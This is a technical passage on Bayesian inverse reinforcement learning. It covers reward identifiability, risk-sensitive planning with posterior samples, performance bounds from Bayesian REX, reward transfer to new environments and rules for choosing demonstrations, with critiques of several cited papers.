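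*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to infer what a language model learned to pursue in training. It compares answers to the same prompts from a base model and a version trained to avoid toxic language, and treats the second model's answer as the preferred one. The reward is a weighted sum of features from inside the model. The weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variances, and the approximate posterior also treats them as independent. The data arrive in five rounds, and each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior.

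Bou and colleagues measure progress mainly by the log-determinant of the fitted covariance matrix, which for an independent fit is the sum of the log-variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the log-determinant was −196 after a single round and −897 after the sequential procedure. Accuracy on pairs was 76% after the single round and 75% after the sequential procedure. They conclude that the sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability".

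A falling log-determinant shows that the fitted distribution has become more concentrated, but not in which directions. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 features. A fall of 701 could mean that every weight's variance fell by 29%, or that 100 variances fell by a factor of about 1,100 while the other 1,948 did not change.

An independent fit also overstates how much the posterior contracts as the number of choices grows. When that number rises from 250 to 25,000 in the ridge example, the exact log-determinant falls by 4.6, because only the identified direction narrows. The log-determinant of the independent fit falls by 9.2, because both of its variances shrink.

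Splitting the data into rounds can't add information, because exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or in five. If the single round and the sequential procedure used the same pairs, the whole difference between them would come from the approximation. If the single round used fewer pairs, the additional data in the sequential procedure should produce some contraction.

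Model size also distorts the comparison between models. Bou and colleagues take the log-determinant of −1,285 for the larger Llama-3.1-8B as a sign that its reward is more identifiable. But that model has 4,096 features, twice as many as the smaller one, so its log-determinant sums twice as many log-variances. The average log-variance was −0.31 for the larger model and −0.44 for the smaller one. If every weight started with a variance of 1, the variances therefore shrank more on average in the smaller model.

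Other results in *The Alignment Auditor* are more useful to an auditor. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the inferred reward identified the altered texts much better than a toxicity score did. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Part of that correlation comes from the form of the model, because in a linear model with independent weights, unusually large features produce a large variance even before the model is fitted to data. A model trained on the first round's reward produced evasive fragments of text, while training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers. This is evidence that the average reward improved, which can happen without any change in the unidentified directions.

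In the same setup, some combinations of weights may make no difference to any pair in the data. For example, if the two options in every pair differ by the same amount on two features, the data cannot identify the difference between those features' weights. Because the prior is Gaussian with equal variances, the exact posterior variance of such a combination equals its prior variance, however many rounds of such data the analyst adds. If the fitted variance is lower, the approximation caused the reduction.

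## When does uncertainty that comes from the prior change a decision?

Uncertainty about a reward changes a decision only if the best choice differs among plausible rewards. Skalse and colleagues extend this into a test for any use of a learned reward, in which the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same answer. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β leave open only reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of the original environment. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for finding an optimal policy there, but not for predicting that policy's return, which can differ among the rewards that fit.

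### Return, regret and risk

Shaping changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a policy's regret, which is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return.

In the two-room house, the return from staying in the warm room forever was exactly 10 higher than the return from switching rooms at every step, although each return had a posterior standard deviation of 5 under a prior standard deviation of 1. The 5th percentiles of the two returns were −0.7 and −10.7. With a prior standard deviation of 10, they would be about −75 and −85, but staying would still be better by 10. The level of the returns matters only if the analyst compares a return with a fixed number, for example by requiring a 95% probability that it is positive, because the result then depends on the prior.

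Two common measures of risk depend on the level of the return. Value at risk is a low percentile of the return across the posterior, such as the 5th. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in the cases below that percentile. If the only remaining uncertainty is about shaping, both measures still rank policies correctly, because shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

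With limited demonstrations, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a posterior consists of two equally likely rewards, and a cautious planner compares policies A and B by their lowest return under either reward. The second row of the table shows the returns after replacing each reward with an equivalent one, which subtracts 20 from both policies' returns under the first reward and adds 20 to both under the second.

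| Version | First reward: A, B | Second reward: A, B | Lowest return: A, B | Largest regret: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 12 | −10, −11 | −10, −11 | 2, 1 |
| Equivalent | −10, −8 | 10, 9 | −10, −8 | 2, 1 |

The planner chooses A in the first row and B in the second, although no demonstration could distinguish the two versions. The lowest return comes from whichever reward has the lower level, so that reward alone determines the choice. A planner that minimizes the largest regret chooses B in both rows.

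*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents a planner that balances the average outcome against the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The user can apply it to the return or to the return minus the demonstrator's return. Shaping doesn't affect the second version if both returns start from the same states and cover the same period.

Subtracting the demonstrator's return also makes exact imitation risk-free by this measure, because it scores 0 under every reward. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that a cautious policy will therefore imitate the demonstrator where the reward weights are very uncertain. Where the posterior gives high probability to some states being good or bad, the policy can still outperform the demonstrator by visiting the good ones more and the bad ones less.

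### The performance bounds of Bayesian REX

With Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues compute each policy's expected return under every sampled reward and report the 5th percentile as a lower bound on performance. They tested the bounds on four recordings of a person playing the racing game Enduro, each 3,325 steps long.

| Recording | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
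| Plays well | 246.7 | −113.2 | 359.9 |
| Alternately passes cars and falls back | 230.0 | −130.4 | 360.4 |
| Stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 351.4 |
| Rams other cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 362.7 |

The gap between the mean and the bound is nearly the same for all four recordings, even though Brown and colleagues describe the ramming player as the riskiest and the good player as the least risky. Uncertainty about a shared level would produce this pattern. Because the gaps are so similar, the bounds rank the recordings in the same order as the means. Four 1,000-step recordings of the shooting game Beam Rider show the same pattern, with gaps between 5.8 and 6.6. The percentiles of the differences in return between recordings would show how certain the ranking is.

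Uncertainty about a constant added to every reward matters when policies last for different lengths of time. In a game that ends, adding a positive constant favours policies that keep the game going, so it isn't a form of shaping. Brown and colleagues tested a Beam Rider policy that never acts and survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps. It had the highest mean predicted return of the policies they compared, 102.5, but a 5th percentile of −1,557. The gap between the mean and the 5th percentile was only 0.017 per step, compared with 0.009 for the best trained policy, which lasted about 3,000 steps. The 5th percentile was correctly low for the useless policy, mainly because small uncertainties added up over a very long game.

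### Averaging over rewards of different sizes

An analyst who must choose one policy can plan with the posterior mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir justify this in Theorem 3. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment. The average value across the posterior therefore equals the value under the average reward. A policy's loss is the optimal value minus its value. The optimal value for each sampled reward doesn't depend on the chosen policy, so maximizing the average value also minimizes the average loss.

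The theorem is stated for any norm of the vector of losses across states, but the proof works only for their sum. Suppose rewards X and Y are equally likely. In one state, action a loses 1 under X, while action b loses 1.1 under Y. In another state, the action that is better on average loses 2 under Y. The mean reward favours a in the first state. But if the total loss is the square root of the summed squares, choosing a gives an average loss of 1.5 and choosing b only 1.14, because with b both losses occur under Y. The theorem does hold for the return from a given start state, which is what most analysts care about.

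The average gives more weight to rewards under which the policies differ more. Suppose 60% of the samples favour policy A by 1 and 40% favour policy B by 10. B is then better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. If the analyst first rescales every sample so that the two policies differ by 1, A is better on average by 0.2.

Rescaling in effect gives each sample one vote, regardless of the stakes. That would be a serious mistake if the 40% represent a real chance that A leads over a cliff. But if the factor of 10 comes from a prior chosen for convenience, the unscaled average depends on an arbitrary number.

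Uncertainty about the reward's scale doesn't affect which policy is chosen if scale and direction are independent in the posterior. The mean reward is then the average scale times the average direction, and multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change its optimal policy. Dividing each sampled reward by its length would therefore leave the chosen policy unchanged. Scale and direction are independent in the posterior if the demonstrator is optimal and the priors are independent zero-mean Gaussians with equal variances.

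The prior's scale can change a decision, as it does for the hiker who took a dry detour ten times out of ten. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the weight on mud had a posterior mean of −11, so a planner using the mean would walk up to 11 extra steps to avoid one muddy cell. With a prior standard deviation of 20, the mean would be about −19, and the planner would walk up to 19. The ten trips show that the hiker would walk at least a few extra steps to avoid a muddy cell, but they provide almost no evidence for choosing between 11 and 19.

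### The posterior mean and the most probable reward

Choi and Kim object to planning with the posterior mean because it can contradict the demonstrations, as it did in their example with five states arranged in a line and a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between. The demonstrator always takes the first action, which is optimal in every state.

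Only the two end rewards are unknown, and each has a Gaussian prior centred on its true value with standard deviation 1. Under the posterior mean reward, the second action is still better in the leftmost state, while optimising the most probable reward gives the demonstrator's policy.

The bounds on the rewards help to explain this. If a move off either end leaves the agent in place, the demonstrated action is best in the leftmost state only when the left reward is below about 26% of the right one. The Gaussian priors peak at 0.1 and 1, but Choi and Kim also require both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. This restriction moves the prior means to 0.47 and 0.54, so the left mean is 87% of the right one. The demonstrations didn't move the posterior mean far enough to bring that ratio below 26%. The most probable reward had an advantage because the prior peaked at the true reward.

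The example doesn't refute Theorem 3. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of those rewards satisfies them too. A demonstrated action can be suboptimal under the posterior mean only because the Boltzmann model allows for mistakes, and so gives some probability to rewards under which that action was wrong. An analyst who believes this model may be right to override a demonstrated action. If the analyst knows that every demonstrated action was optimal, the likelihood should rule out rewards under which any of them was not, and the demonstrated actions would then be optimal under the posterior mean.

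Experiments don't settle whether the most probable reward or the posterior mean is the better summary. Choi and Kim compared them on grids with the true Gaussian prior, measuring the value lost by planning with each. On a 24 × 24 grid with 36 unknown weights, the loss was 0.16 for the most probable reward and 2.21 for the mean. The other three comparisons were much closer, for example 0.45 against 0.54. With the correct prior and likelihood, no method can do better than the exact posterior mean on average across rewards drawn from the prior. The gaps must therefore come from sampling error, a likelihood that didn't match the demonstrator, or chance.

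In the Bayesian REX experiments, policies trained on the mean reward scored higher than policies trained on the most probable reward in three of five Atari games. The largest difference was in Enduro, where the scores were 488 and 135. In the other two games, policies trained on the most probable reward scored slightly higher.

### A new environment

Two rewards can have the same best policy in one environment and different best policies in another. Suppose two rewards for the two-room house depend on the state and the chosen action. Reward 1 gives 1 for each step the person stays in the warm room. Reward 2 gives 9 for trying to enter the warm room and −10 for leaving it. If the door always works, the two rewards are equivalent. Now suppose the person moves to a house where the door into the warm room sticks half the time.

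A person in the warm room should stay there under reward 1 but leave under reward 2, because reward 2 gives another 9 for each push on the stuck door. Under reward 2, leaving every time they get in has a return of about 18, compared with 0 for staying. If the 9 were for arriving in the warm room instead of for trying, reward 2 would still be a shaped copy of reward 1, and staying would be best under both. Nobody can tell from a log of the first house whether the 9 is for trying or for arriving, because every attempt there succeeded.

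Staying is the best action under the posterior mean reward from the independent Gaussian prior, because that prior gives small rewards higher probability. This is a sensible guess about people and doors, but the demonstrations don't support it over the alternative.

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state (Theorem 4.2). If a learned reward is used in an environment with different transition probabilities, then for every state and action where the probabilities differ, the average reward in the new environment can take any value, even though the reward fits the original environment perfectly.

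In the bus example, the bus is on time with probability 0.8 in training, and the passenger's choices show that the average reward for taking it is 0. In the new environment, that probability is 0.79. A reward of −100 for arriving on time and 400 for arriving late averages 0 in training but 5 in the new environment. Other pairs of rewards that average 0 in training could produce any other average in the new environment, with larger rewards giving averages further from 0.

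A prior makes such extreme rewards improbable. If the two outcomes have independent Gaussian priors with standard deviation 1, the new average has a posterior standard deviation of 0.012. If the bus were on time in half of cases, that standard deviation would be 0.36. The theorem shows that demonstrations can't rule out a failure of transfer. The posterior also gives the probability of a failure, but in this direction that probability comes from the prior.

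Theorem 4.2 relies on redistribution, so it doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the state or on the state and action. Using such a reward assumes that the demonstrator cares about the outcome only through its effect on what happens later. Using one also doesn't guarantee transfer, since both rewards in the sticking-door example have this form.

Lazzati and Metelli divide methods for choosing a policy in a new environment into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations and follow its optimal policy. Worst-case methods minimize the largest regret over the rewards that fit, and average-case methods minimize the average regret under a prior. The last two need a limit on the size of the rewards, because without one the largest regret is infinite for every policy and the average regret under a flat prior diverges. Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging because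 they consider best-case methods too optimistic and worst-case methods often too cautious.

### Planning for the worst cases

The width of the prior can change what a cautious planner does. Suppose the demonstrations don't test mud, each step has a reward of −1, and the weight on mud has a Gaussian prior with mean 0. A planner that uses the mean ignores mud whatever the prior's standard deviation is. A planner that uses the average of the worst 10% of cases treats a muddy cell as having a reward of −1.75 times the prior's standard deviation. It would walk up to one extra step to avoid the cell if the standard deviation were 1, and up to 17 if it were 10.

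Brown, Niekum and Petrik argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. They also warn that planning only for rare bad outcomes can lead to absurd behavior, such as a car never merging onto a busy highway.

In the QVIRL paper, Bajgar and colleagues measured how caution affected returns on the same 100 random 8 × 8 grids they had used to test QVIRL's calibration. For each method, one policy maximized the average return across the posterior, and another maximized the average return in the worst 10% of cases. The returns in the table are scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's samples as the posterior.

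| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

The policy that is optimal under the true reward scores −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, below AVRIL's cautious policy, whose true return is only 36.7. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the optimal policy enters the others, where the posterior allows for negative rewards. The optimal policy is based on the true rewards of these cells, which the analyst doesn't know. A low score on this measure can therefore mean that a policy is bad, or that it uses information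 missing from the demonstrations.

Caution made little difference when the samples were accurate. ValueWalk's cautious policy gained about 2 points in the worst cases and lost about 4 on average, while its true return hardly changed. QVIRL's cautious policy lost 17 points on average without a clear gain in the worst cases. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to a less accurate approximation of the posterior's tails. Caution improved AVRIL's policies on all three measures, but they remained poor.

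Bayesian REX's lower bound was also too low for a good policy in the Atari game Breakout. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. Its bound was −370, while a policy that never released the ball scored 0 points and had a bound of 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that the good policy hit layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached, so the rankings did not rule out that hitting them was bad. They then added one recording of each policy to the rankings, placing the good policy above all the demonstrations and the inactive one below them. The good policy's bound rose to 289, and the inactive policy's fell to −13.5.

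### Choosing what to ask next

An analyst can also ask for another demonstration instead of planning around the uncertainty. One rule is to start it from the state with the highest expected information gain, the average reduction in the entropy of the reward posterior. A demonstration depends only on the identified part of the reward, so an analyst following this rule never favours a starting state because of an unidentified direction. But an analyst who keeps asking until the total entropy falls below a fixed level might never stop, because that entropy includes the unidentified directions.

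The rule can still favour questions whose answers wouldn't change any decision. Suppose β = 2 and the analyst can query one of two states, each with two actions. In the first, one action is better by either 1 or 2, with equal probability. In the second, the actions differ by 0.2, but the analyst doesn't know which is better. One choice by the demonstrator in the first state gives an average of 0.032 bits of information about the reward, compared with 0.028 in the second. The rule therefore selects the first state, where the analyst already knows the best action.

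Other measures of uncertainty can lead to worse questions. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that selects the state with the most uncertain Q-values. In a grid with a few types of obstacle, the rule did better than random selection at first but later did worse, because it kept returning to states where the remaining uncertainty could not be reduced. In a grid with a separate random reward in each cell, it had no advantage even at the start. Shaping leaves Q-values uncertain no matter how many demonstrations there are, so high uncertainty about them is a poor reason to ask a question.

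In their paper on PAC apprenticeship learning, Bajgar and colleagues propose focusing on regret instead. Their rule, PAC-EIG, sorts each alternative action into three groups: no better than the action the learner would take, better by no more than a set threshold, or better by more than that threshold. It selects the demonstration that should reveal the most about which group each action belongs in. Under this rule, learning how much better the learner's action is has no value once the analyst knows that it is best.

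They prove that the rule eventually produces a policy that is probably close to optimal, but their bound on the number of demonstrations needed is far too large to be useful. For 100 states, 5 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and a 90% chance of regret below 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion.

In practice, the rules needed far fewer questions. On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the learner expects to visit reached zero regret within 50 single-state questions. Unweighted PAC-EIG and the rule that maximizes information about the reward both had higher regret. The advantage therefore came from ignoring parts of the grid that the learner would rarely visit. On an 8 × 8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, choosing questions for information about the reward worked about as well as choosing them for information about regret.

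The 2026 experiments with QVIRL tested whether an approximate posterior is good enough to choose questions. On random grids, with up to 30 questions chosen to learn about the reward, QVIRL did almost as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10. On a simulated spacecraft landing task, Bajgar and colleagues tried two rules for choosing demonstrations: information gain about the reward, and the older ActiveVaR, which selects starting states where the learner's regret could be high. QVIRL learned substantially faster with either rule than with randomly chosen demonstrations.
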